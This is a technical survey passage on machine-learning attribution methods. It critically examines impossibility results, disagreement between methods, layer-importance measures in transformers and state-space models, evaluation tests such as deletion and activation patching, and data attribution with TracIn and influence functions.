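- **The class of possible models is rich.** It contains functions that behave in any of the ways under consideration near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent such functions exactly.
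- **The user relies only on the scores.**

The second premise matters because if the table used a baseline of 0.9, the first two functions would score 0.1 and −0.1, which have the correct signs.

Suppose the user must decide whether the output rises or falls near the input, and answers "falls" with probability $h(s)$ after seeing the scores $s$. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the rising models and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the falling ones. Specificity and sensitivity are the lowest probabilities of a correct answer in each group (this sensitivity has nothing to do with the Sensitivity axiom):

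$$\text{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \big[1 - h(s(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(s(f)).$$

The theorem is that $\text{Spec} + \text{Sens} \le 1$. Answering "falls" with a fixed probability $\tau$, regardless of the scores, already achieves $(1 - \tau) + \tau = 1$, so in this sense the scores are no better than random guessing.

The proof needs only one rising model and one falling model with the same scores. The user answers "falls" with the same probability $h(s)$ for both, so specificity is at most $1 - h(s)$ and sensitivity is at most $h(s)$. Bilodeau and colleagues build the pair by fixing each model's behaviour near the input and adjusting a straight line outside that range until the score reaches any chosen value, as in the last row of the table. The failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user cares about, while Han and colleagues' no free lunch theorem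 guarantees only that an explanation fails in some neighbourhood.

The proof uses only sums of one-feature functions. Occlusion with a fixed baseline gives the same scores on these functions as a complete and linear method, so the bound also applies to occlusion, although occlusion isn't complete in general.

### Local questions and distant ones

The plain gradient distinguishes the first three functions, with slopes of 1, −1 and 0, because it does not depend on the baseline. For the same reason, it fails on distant changes. For the second function, extrapolating from the slope at 1 gives a rise in output from 1 to 2 when the feature is lowered to 0, but the output actually falls to 0, a change that the complete score describes exactly.

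Bilodeau and colleagues state that, for a small enough $\delta$, the gradient can perfectly separate models that barely respond to a feature from models that respond more. This is too strong if one $\delta$ must work for a whole class of models, because the proof chooses $\delta$ separately for each function, and functions whose slopes change faster need a smaller $\delta$. For example, $1 + 1000(x - 1)^2$ has a slope of zero at 1, like a constant, but rises by 10 within a distance of 0.1. The gradient's advantage therefore depends on a limit to how fast slopes change.

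### Eight datasets and repeated queries

To see whether real networks behave this badly, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks from different seeds on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. They then checked if the scores could predict whether raising the feature was better than lowering it and whether the output was unusually responsive to the feature.

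SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the images, every method performed close to random guessing. The image results are weak evidence for the theorem because they don't distinguish the methods it covers from the plain gradient.

Some of the poor results on direction may have arisen because the experiment treated a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. Even for a linear model, an Integrated Gradients score has the opposite sign from the weight whenever the feature is below its baseline. The tabular features were centred, so their average was zero and many values lay below the zero baseline. A linear model would therefore have produced many errors too. This may help to explain why using each feature's minimum value as the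 baseline, which no feature can fall below, generally did better than using zero. Dividing each score by the feature's difference from its baseline would have been a fairer test, but the theorem would still apply, since it covers every way of using the scores.

The alternative is to put the question to the model directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect any response of at least $\epsilon$ within a range of length $\delta$. The narrowest possible bump of height $\epsilon$ is $2\epsilon/L$ wide. If it lies wholly inside the range, $n$ random queries hit it with probability

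$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries are enough for a 92 per cent chance of detecting a response. A model that doesn't respond never triggers a false alarm. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar guarantee for ten pixels of a possible watermark on an X-ray would take about 20,000 queries.

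### How far the worst case reaches

The theorem is about the worst models in a rich class, and training may rarely produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by averaging over simple models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They find that at $x = 1$ the score and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of the models. With $n = 2$ and a baseline distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.75, the share is 31 per cent. But their proof assumes that the baseline has mean zero, and the stated result omits this condition. With a single baseline of 0.87, the signs differ for only about 1 per cent of the models, because the baseline is close to the input.

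Limits on curvature also help. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, regard the impossibility result as a product of very general assumptions. They study complete methods that give irrelevant features a score of zero, that are linear in the stronger sense that scores add up whenever models do, and whose scores change by at most $L_x$ times the largest difference between two models' outputs. For $d$ features between 0 and 1, they prove that the scores stay close to the gradient times the distance from the baseline:

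$$\big\|s(x) - \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x')\big\| \le \frac{L_x\, d}{2}\, M,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $M$ is the largest curvature of the model.

With one feature, the slope at the input is within $M/2$ of the score. If $M$ is below 2, a score of 1 therefore guarantees that the output is rising at the input. The function $3x - 2x^2$ has a score of 1 and a slope of −1, which is possible because its curvature is 4.

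With many features, the general bound is much looser. For Shapley values, $L_x$ can be taken as $2\sqrt{d}$, so with 20 features the scores may differ from the gradient-based ones by up to about $89M$. Integrated Gradients doesn't meet the condition on $L_x$, because a tiny ripple in the output can have steep slopes along the path. But averaging the gradient directly gives it a bound of $M\sqrt{d}/2$. Whether either bound is useful depends on the network's curvature, which may not be low. The gradients of the image classifiers that Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated changed greatly between nearly identical images.

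One could also object that some users do not want a local prediction. If they want to divide the difference between the output and its baseline value among the features, the slope at the input is irrelevant. A score of 1 for the second function is then correct, because the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, and the theorem does not show otherwise.

Scores that divide credit among features can mislead people who use them to judge effects. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio. The theorem assumes features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't apply directly to the yes-or-no choice of keeping or dropping a rule. The inference can still fail because rules can interact. Suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of two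 rules is in force and 0 otherwise. With both in force, each rule's Shapley value is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero, yet dropping either rule changes the output by 1.

### Assumptions that restore information

How much a score reveals depends on what the user already knows about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, represent that knowledge as a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$. Once the user sees the prediction at $x_0$, only the functions that match it remain possible. Once the user also sees the explanation, only those that match both remain:

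$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} \subseteq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} \subseteq \mathcal{F}.$$

An explanation is informative if it has a positive probability of ruling out some previously possible pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. It is uninformative if the functions consistent with the explanation can still produce every pattern that was possible before, however large the sample.

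| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope; all polynomials | Functions with limits on both the slope and how fast it changes; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |
| SHAP (marginal) | Decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |

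The negative result for the gradient holds because changing a function in just a tiny region around $x_0$ can give it any slope there without affecting its predictions on the sample. A limit on how fast the slope changes prevents this. If the slope at $x_0$ is 1 and changes by at most 4 per unit, the output stays above its present value for any increase in the input smaller than 0.5. The gradient's advantage over complete methods required the same kind of limit. Günther and colleagues show that knowing the gradient is stable near $x_0$ is also enough. For a ReLU network, a user could check this by finding the distance from the input to the nearest point where the slope changes.

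The SHAP scores at $x_0$ depend on the model's average output and on its values at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, random inputs almost never share one exactly, so a deep enough tree can use tiny leaves to fit any finite sample and still have the prescribed SHAP scores at $x_0$. A tree of fixed depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it cannot always do both once the sample is large enough.

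For sums of one-feature trees, SHAP divides the credit perfectly, giving each feature $f_j(x_j) - \mathrm{E}[f_j(X_j)]$, its own contribution relative to the average. But even this score reflects only one value of $f_j$, and without a limit on tree depth it doesn't constrain $f_j$ at other values.

A simple model doesn't guarantee informative attribution scores. For functions that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid, SHAP is informative if the data fill the whole space. But SHAP can become uninformative if two features are always equal, because the scores also depend on the model's values at inputs that never occur.

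The negative results hold for any finite number of gradient or SHAP explanations, because the definition counts only what the user can rule out with certainty. Thousands of gradients that all point the same way do not rule out a wild function, but a user who considers such functions improbable could still take the gradients as evidence of a smooth one. Günther and colleagues leave arguments of this kind to future work.

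Günther and colleagues call informativeness a necessary condition for an explanation to be useful, not a sufficient one, because an explanation counts as informative even if it constrains the model only in a tiny region around the input. They still see a role for uninformative explanations in debugging and data exploration. For high-stakes uses, they suggest giving the recipient information about the model's complexity or stability along with the scores. Their results cover tabular data, not language models.

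### Ranking correlated features

A researcher may also want a ranking that describes the data and not just one trained network. When features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can then have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature $j$ a higher importance than feature $k$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
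- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. (This is unrelated to scores that sum to the change in output.)

The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which holds if, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, one model gives $j$ more importance and another gives $k$ more. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, it puts $j$ first for both models. But a faithful ranking must put $k$ first for the second model, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

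Suppose income ($x_1$) and spending ($x_2$) are always equal in the data. The models $0.7\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2$ and $0.3\,x_1 + 0.7\,x_2$ then make identical predictions for every applicant in the data, but their attribution scores rank the two features in opposite orders. Each ranking is correct for its own model. This differs from redundancy within one model because each model here is linear, so its inputs don't interact.

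The proof follows almost immediately from the premise, because one ranking can't match two opposite ones. The more important question is how often good models disagree like this, and correlation between features alone doesn't ensure that they will. On a breast cancer dataset, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance had a flip rate of 48 per cent across 50 tree-based models, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, had a flip rate of only 2 per cent.

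It remains unclear how large a difference in importance is needed. Caraker and colleagues report flip rates of 48 per cent and zero in two simulations with the same correlation (0.9) and the same difference between the features' true effects (0.2).

Disagreement seems common. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had at least one correlated pair that flipped more than 10 per cent of the time. On the breast cancer data, 87 per cent of all pairs exceeded that threshold for neural networks, compared with 37 per cent for tree-based models. Random sampling in Kernel SHAP explains little of the neural network figure, because only 11 per cent of pairs exceeded the threshold in repeated runs on one fixed network. Differences between test sets inflated the figure for trees, which fell to 23 per cent when every model used the same test set.

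### What averaging over models gives up

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging their importance scores, a procedure they call DASH. In the income example, both features have an average weight of 0.5, so they tie, and the ranking is stable because neither has to come first. Averaging can also make the order of features with different average importance more reliable, since the variance of the mean is inversely proportional to the number of models.

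Features tie exactly only when each dominates equally often, which rarely happens in a finite set of models. The analyst therefore needs a statistical test to decide which small differences to report as ties. For the two tumour measurements, averaging 25 models still left a flip rate of 30 per cent. The reported rate fell to zero with 50 models, but only 50 existed, so the drop probably reflects averaging the same set each time. Under the formula that Caraker and colleagues derive, reducing this pair's flip rate to 5 per cent would take about 120 models.

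Averaging also discards facts about the individual model. Five interchangeable features can be ranked in 120 orders, and a tie doesn't show which order holds for the model in use. Caraker and colleagues describe the lost information as unreliable because retraining would change it, which is a good reason for a scientist studying the data to ignore it. But if a bank has deployed $0.7\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2$, where $x_1$ is an applicant's recorded income, a one-unit error in that income changes the output by 0.7, not the averaged 0.5. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues advise reporting that model's own scores alongside the average, with a warning that the order may change after retraining.

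## When a finding from one method holds under another

The feature that ranks first can change when a model is retrained or when the same model is explained with a different attribution method. An analyst who reads that a network relies on some feature needs to know whether another method would give the same scores, only the same ranking, or only the same conclusion.

In the study-room classifier, gradient × input and Shapley values give different scores but the same ranking, so the book matters most under both methods. The conclusion that the desk's score is 40 per cent of the output of 5 holds only under gradient × input, because the desk's Shapley value is 13 per cent of the output. A conclusion can also hold when two methods rank the inputs differently. The plain gradient and gradient × input rank the investor's two investments in opposite orders, but both show that each investment raises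 the predicted capital.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four regarded scores from different methods as not directly comparable, and looked instead at which features ranked highest, their order and their signs.

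Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures and applied them to LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

| Data and model | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
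| Criminal defendants (COMPAS, 7 features), neural network | All 15 pairs | 14 pairs had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants |
| News sentences, recurrent network | Most pairs, top 11 words | Rank agreement below 0.1 |
| News sentences, recurrent network | Plain gradient and gradient × input, top 11 words | Feature agreement of 0.61 |
| Photographs, ResNet-18 | LIME and Kernel SHAP, on image regions | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
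| Photographs, ResNet-18 | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, on pixels | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

These figures should be compared with chance. Two random orderings of the seven COMPAS features share 71 per cent of their top five on average, so the paper's threshold for non-trivial disagreement, a feature agreement below 0.75, is barely above chance. In the news data, 11 words are about a quarter of a sentence, so random rankings would share about 25 per cent of their top 11 words but put only about 2 per cent in the same position. A rank agreement just below 0.1 is therefore low but better than chance. Rank agreement is also a strict measure, since the orders A, B, C, D, E and B, C, D, E, A contain the same five features but have a rank agreement of zero.

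Knowing which pairs of methods agree is more informative than knowing how many do. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which also measures sensitivity, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which also measures contribution. Pairs that mixed the two groups disagreed. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed on photographs, where both switch the same image regions on and off.

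In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky when using attribution to debug a model, because people who do so tend to reject evidence that the model relies on something unexpected.

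### Disagreement about what to measure

Koenen and Wright trace most disagreement between methods to baselines and other differences in what the methods measure. They tested this on simulated data whose target was the sum of separate effects of 12 features, plus noise. For each feature, they calculated the correlation between its scores and its true effects across 1,000 test cases. Correlations were consistently high for Shapley-based methods, and for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with average values as the baseline. For continuous features, the plain gradient's correlations varied widely around zero.

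The gradient could not have passed this test with linear effects. If a feature's effect is $\beta x$, the correct gradient is $\beta$ for every value of $x$, so any variation in the score comes from the network's imperfect fit. In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the target, and the task was to identify them. With linear effects, the plain gradient did this almost perfectly, while methods with a single baseline did much worse. A method can therefore be poor at dividing a prediction among features but very good at finding which features the model uses.

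The simulations do not establish that baselines cause most disagreement between methods in general. The data had no correlated features or interactions, so the methods could not differ in how they divide an interaction. In a model like the study-room classifier, gradient × input and Shapley values give different attributions even with the same baseline.

### Which layers matter in two kinds of language model

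The same confusion arises when researchers ask which layers of a language model are important. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, separate two meanings of the word. A layer's Necessity is the increase in the loss $\mathcal{L}$ when the model skips that layer. Its Plasticity is the size of the change in its weights $W_\ell$ when the model learns a new task:

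$$N_\ell = \mathcal{L}(\text{model without layer } \ell) - \mathcal{L}(\text{model}), \qquad P_\ell = \|\Delta W_\ell\|.$$

To measure Plasticity, they used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to each weight matrix. They then ranked the layers by each quantity and averaged the rank correlation over ten tasks. They compared transformers with state-space models such as Mamba, which use a running internal state instead of attention to carry information along a text.

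| Models | Correlation between Necessity and Plasticity |
|---|---|
| Eight transformers with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | −0.74 to −0.06, with a mean of −0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B (transformers) | 0.07 and 0.01 |
| Four Mamba models with 0.13 to 2.8 billion parameters | 0.22 to 0.28 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | −0.02 |
| RWKV6-3B (another recurrent design) | 0.54 |
| Zamba2-2.7B (a hybrid of Mamba and attention) | 0.05 |

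In the smaller transformers, the early layers are the most necessary and the late layers change the most. In the Mamba models, the most necessary layers overlap with those that change the most. The correlation between a layer's necessity and how much it changes kept the same sign when Abbes and colleagues replaced LoRA with full fine-tuning in 13 of the models. But Falcon-Mamba-7B is an exception to their statement that every Mamba-style model they evaluated has a positive correlation. The correlation is close to zero in both the largest transformer and the largest state-space model, so the difference between the architectures may not hold in bigger models.

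One of Abbes and colleagues' controls is also weaker than they suggest. Necessity and Plasticity might disagree only because they concern different parts of a layer, so the researchers measured both on the same part. In Llama-3.1-8B the correlation was still negative, at −0.58 for attention and −0.27 for feed-forward networks. In Qwen3-8B it was −0.07 for attention and +0.15 for feed-forward networks, so the control doesn't show that the correlation is reliably negative.

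Across the transformers, the average size of a layer's weight gradient had a correlation of 0.47 with Necessity and −0.66 with Plasticity. Using gradients to predict which layers fine-tuning would change most would therefore tend to pick layers at the wrong end of the network. In Mamba models, the gradient correlates positively with both, so the same method would be less misleading.

The choice of measure also changed whether fine-tuning the highest-ranked layers worked better. Abbes and colleagues compared fine-tuning only the highest-ranked layers with fine-tuning only the lowest-ranked ones. On a long-document task, the highest-ranked layers did better in nine of ten transformers when ranked by Plasticity, but in only two of ten when ranked by Necessity. On a question-answering task, they did better in three of ten when ranked by Plasticity and nine of ten when ranked by Necessity. These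 counts include improvements of any size, and the improvements were often small.

Abbes and colleagues also offer a proof that Necessity should concentrate in the early half of a transformer and Plasticity in the late half. It makes four assumptions:

- The response of each layer to a change in its input has a limit, $\beta$.
- The first layer's contribution is at least $\kappa$ times as large as any other layer's.
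- A share $\tau$ of the gradient available for fine-tuning, more than half, lies in the late half.
- The first layer's contribution does not cancel out on average.

For a network of $L$ layers, let $\delta$ be the early half's share of Necessity plus the late half's share of Plasticity, minus 1. The claimed bound is

$$\delta \ge \tau - \frac{L(1+\beta)^L}{\kappa + L(1+\beta)^L}.$$

The bound is weak for deep networks. With 32 layers, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 100$, the fraction is 0.87, so the bound guarantees a positive $\delta$ only if $\tau$ exceeds 0.87. With $\beta = 0.5$ the fraction is almost exactly 1. The third assumption also comes close to assuming the result for Plasticity, and the proof wrongly treats shares of squared updates as shares of the updates themselves. If five early layers each change by 1 and a single late layer changes by 3, the late layer has 64 per cent of the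 squared total but only 38 per cent of the plain total. Even a valid bound would not determine the sign of the rank correlation, so Abbes and colleagues add an assumption about the shape of the two profiles. The evidence for the split is therefore the measured correlations.

### Rankings of methods across vision models

A researcher might avoid these choices by using the attribution method that did best in a benchmark. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a result carries over to a different architecture. The study ran 13 methods on 1,000 photographs, using one convolutional classifier (ResNet-50) and seven vision transformers of different designs.

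Two metrics measure localisation. The Pointing Game records how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the smallest box around the object. The energy-based version measures the share of the total score that falls inside the object's exact outline. Each cell in the table gives the box result first and the outline result second.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
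| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ (weights from higher derivatives) | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| VarGrad (variance of the gradient under noise) | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Plain gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| Random map | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 |

Grad-CAM is among the best methods on ResNet-50 but does worse than a random point on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that omits the softmax and needs less compute. The average correlation between Pointing Game rankings was 0.35 across all pairs of classifiers and 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the change may come from size instead of architecture, since the classifiers ranged from about 9 to 88 million parameters.

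Results depend on the measure as well as the model. Grad-CAM has a perfect box score on three of the transformers, but only 51 to 60 per cent of its total attribution on those models falls on the object itself. The objects are large and central, so the peak of a coarse map can easily fall inside the box. On ViT-B/16, attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, was the most stable method under small input changes, but its box score was 0.64, barely above chance.

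Neither localisation measure tests whether a map is faithful to the network. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should have high scores outside the boat, and both measures would penalise the method that produced it.

The benchmark also included faithfulness correlation, which compares the total score of a random set of pixels with the effect of removing them. The averages ranged only from −0.07 to 0.09, and a statistical test showed no consistent order among the methods ($p = 0.57$). Nishankar and colleagues describe the results as noise, citing a standard deviation of about 0.23 for single-image scores. But an average over 1,000 images would have a standard error of only about 0.007, so some differences within one classifier may be real. The statistical test does not address those differences, because it checks whether the methods keep the same order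 across classifiers.

They took the absolute value of every score before calculating any measure, which may also have weakened the correlation. For $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, removing the features changes the output by −1 and +1, and the correct scores are 1 and −1. Taking absolute values makes both scores 1, and identical scores can't correlate with the output changes.

### Agreement between methods that share a fault

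Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 per cent of a network's components matter, and a method gives near-zero scores to all the irrelevant components and, by mistake, to a tenth of the ones that matter. A component with a near-zero score then has a 2.4 per cent chance of mattering. If a second method has the same error rate but its errors are independent of the first's, a component that both methods score near zero has only a 0.25 per cent chance of mattering. If both methods miss the same components, the chance stays at 2.4 per cent.

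Methods from different families can easily agree because they share a failure mode. On a ReLU network, LRP-ε is the same method as gradient × input, so it makes the same mistakes. Occlusion and the plain gradient both give zero to each of two redundant inputs. A better check on a low gradient score is a method that fails under different conditions, such as adding the component to a corrupted run as well as removing it from a clean one.

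Agreement between methods can also be a property of the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models that lets developers control how much explanations disagree. This may be useful to someone who needs consistent explanations, but agreement on the new model doesn't show which method was right about the old one. It also doesn't prove that the new explanations are correct, since the training could favour models on which the methods fail together.

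### Tests that repeat the fault

Evaluating each method against the model avoids relying on agreement, but the evaluation can have the same weaknesses. Deletion tests remove features in order of their scores and record the output. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly when the highest-scoring features go first. Consider

$$f(x) = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$$

at $(1, 1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero. Occlusion gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.3, and Shapley values give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3.

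| Ranking | Order of deletion | Output before deletion | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Occlusion scores higher than Shapley values if the test stops after one deletion, but lower if it stops after two. A test that restores each feature before deleting the next would always favour occlusion, because it repeats occlusion's own calculation.

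A deletion test can also confirm an error that comes from unrealistic inputs. In the earlier model $x_1 + 10\max(0,\, |x_1 - x_2| - 1)$, where the two features are always equal in real data, occlusion gives $x_1$ a score of −8 at $(2, 2)$. Setting $x_1$ to zero in a deletion test raises the output from 2 to 10, which appears to verify the score. But when both features fall together, as they do in real data, the output falls. This is missingness bias in the test instead of the method, and repeating the test with a different baseline would at least show whether the result depends on the baseline.

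Remove and Retrain (ROAR) is designed to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar inputs. The analyst deletes the highest-ranked features from the training and test data, trains a new model on what remains, and measures the loss of accuracy. However, the new model can rely on different features from the original. If income and spending are always equal and the original model uses only income, a model retrained without income can use spending and be just as accurate, so the test would wrongly suggest that income was unimportant to the original model.

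Rao and colleagues note that a removed patch may still influence a network through its shape and location. If an attribution map outlines the object, deleting the highest-scoring pixels leaves a hole in the shape of a dog or a boat, and a retrained model could learn to classify images by the shape of the hole. The map would then appear to be wrong even though the important pixels had high scores.

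Researchers often treat activation patching as the ground truth for components. Suppose $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the function above are attention heads, with activations of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Ground truth | Effect of each head | Correlation with the gradient estimate from the clean run (0, 0, 0.3) | Correlation with Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
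| Corrupt one head in the clean run | 0, 0 and 0.3 | 1 | −1 |
| Restore one head in the corrupted run | 1, 1 and 0.3 | −1 | 1 |

Reversing the direction of the patch turns a perfect result into the worst possible one for both methods. A different contrasting prompt can also change the supposed ground truth. The correlations for relevance patching and the errors of second-order corrections therefore accurately measure how well a method predicts isolated patches between the chosen prompts, but not whether it finds every component that can perform the task.

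The evaluation measures need the same scrutiny as the methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that benchmarks now offer so many measures that users still don't know how to choose a method.

### Tests with known answers

A stronger design makes some scores provably wrong. Rao, Böhle and Schiele designed the four-photograph grid test described earlier to do this in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. In an older version of the test, the network processes the whole grid, and the score for a class is supposed to fall on the photograph of that class. But if the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one may raise the output for the other, so a map that highlights both could be correct.

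Their design, DiFull, removes this ambiguity by cutting every connection between one photograph's output and the other three photographs. Unlike covering the other photographs with grey, this prevents the network from responding even to the shape of the covering. The test then measures the share of the positive scores $A^+$ that falls on the right photograph:

$$L = \frac{\text{sum of } A^+ \text{ on the connected photograph}}{\text{sum of } A^+ \text{ on the whole grid}}.$$

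A correct map has $L = 1$, and a uniform map has $L = 1/4$. Two opposite corners contain photographs of the same class, which exposes methods that highlight anything resembling the class. In one example, Grad-CAM highlighted a second butterfly that could not have affected the output. This can happen because Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole grid, so a channel that responds to butterflies adds to the attribution at both butterflies.

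Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, which is easier than explaining the whole network. Rao and colleagues also compared methods at the same layer, where the differences between some of them essentially vanished.

DiFull covers only one kind of error. The output's derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero, so at the input layer the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients all give every pixel in the wrong photographs a score of zero. This would hold even if saturation or a bad baseline made their scores on the right photograph useless. The formula also leaves out negative scores, wherever they fall.

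Testing for other faults requires other cases with known answers. Koenen and Wright know the true effects in their simulated data, but a trained network may have learned a different rule, so a low correlation could come from the network rather than the attribution method. Setting the network's weights by hand avoids this problem. This section uses small functions so that anyone can calculate the effect of every possible removal. A method may behave differently on a large trained network, so known-answer tests are better at revealing that a method is faulty than at confirming that it is sound.

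### From features to components and training data

Faults and fixes might carry over between fields as well as between methods. Data attribution scores training examples by their effect on the trained model. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2025 case for a unified view, argue that data attribution uses the same techniques as feature and component attribution.

| Technique | Input features | Components | Training examples |
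|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace one part | Occlusion | Activation patching | Leave one example out and retrain |
| Average over subsets | SHAP | Neuron Shapley | Data Shapley |
| Use derivatives | Gradient × input | Attribution patching | Influence functions |
| Fit a linear model to random removals | LIME | COAR | Datamodels |

They expect researchers to find new methods by filling gaps in such a table. For example, they noted that second derivatives were common in data attribution but unused for components, and suggested trying them there. Zhang and Wang's correction to attribution patching later used them with mixed results, so the analogy was useful for choosing a worthwhile experiment but not for predicting its outcome.

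Zhang and colleagues discuss the opposing view that the fields have different goals and will benefit from developing separately. Researchers use data attribution to select training data, for instance, and component attribution to reverse-engineer a model's algorithms. Findings from one field may also not carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prediction whose feature scores show no reliance on a sensitive attribute, although some neurons encode biased patterns. Both findings can be correct, for example if the network infers the attribute from a postcode.

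**Path integration.** Zhang and colleagues list Integrated Gradients, TracIn and path patching as methods that accumulate results along a path. The resemblance is real for the first two. TracIn follows the model's weights $\theta_t$ through training. Each time the model trains on example $j$ with step size $\eta$, the example earns credit for the estimated drop in the loss on a test input:

$$s_j = \sum_{t \,:\, j \text{ used at } t} \eta\; \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_j(\theta_t).$$

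Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, which starts at 0, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$ for the test input and for two identical training examples, A and B. With a step size of 0.5, training on A moves the weight to 0.5, and then training on B moves it to 0.75.

| Example | TracIn score | Actual drop in test loss at its step | Increase in final test loss if left out |
|---|---|---|---|
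| A, used first | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| B, used second | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The scores are a third too high because the gradient shrinks during each step, which is the familiar linear approximation error. Integrated Gradients corrects this error by averaging the gradient between two inputs. Averaging the test gradient over each step also works here, and gives exactly 0.375 and 0.094.

The meaning of the path does not carry over from Integrated Gradients to TracIn, because Integrated Gradients follows a line that the analyst chooses and TracIn follows the route that training took. TracIn can therefore give one of two duplicate training examples a higher score only because it came first, even though leaving out either one has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues consider it a limitation that leave-one-out scores and influence functions give duplicates identical scores, but identical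 scores are correct for someone deciding which example to delete. Path patching has less in common with either method, since its path is a chain of connections between components and involves no integral.

**Influence functions.** An influence function estimates the effect of leaving out an example without retraining. If $\theta$ minimises the total training loss and $H$ is the Hessian of that loss, the estimated change in the weights is

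$$\theta_{\text{without } j} - \theta \approx H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_j(\theta).$$

For a least-squares line, one can calculate the error of this estimate exactly. Fitting $y = \theta x$ to the points $(3, 6)$ and $(1, 0)$, with a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$ for each, gives a slope of 1.8. Without the first point the slope is 0, so removing that point changes it by −1.8. At the fitted slope, the first point's gradient is $(5.4 - 6) \times 3 = -1.8$ and $H = 9 + 1 = 10$, so the influence function gives $-1.8/10 = -0.18$, a tenth of the true change.

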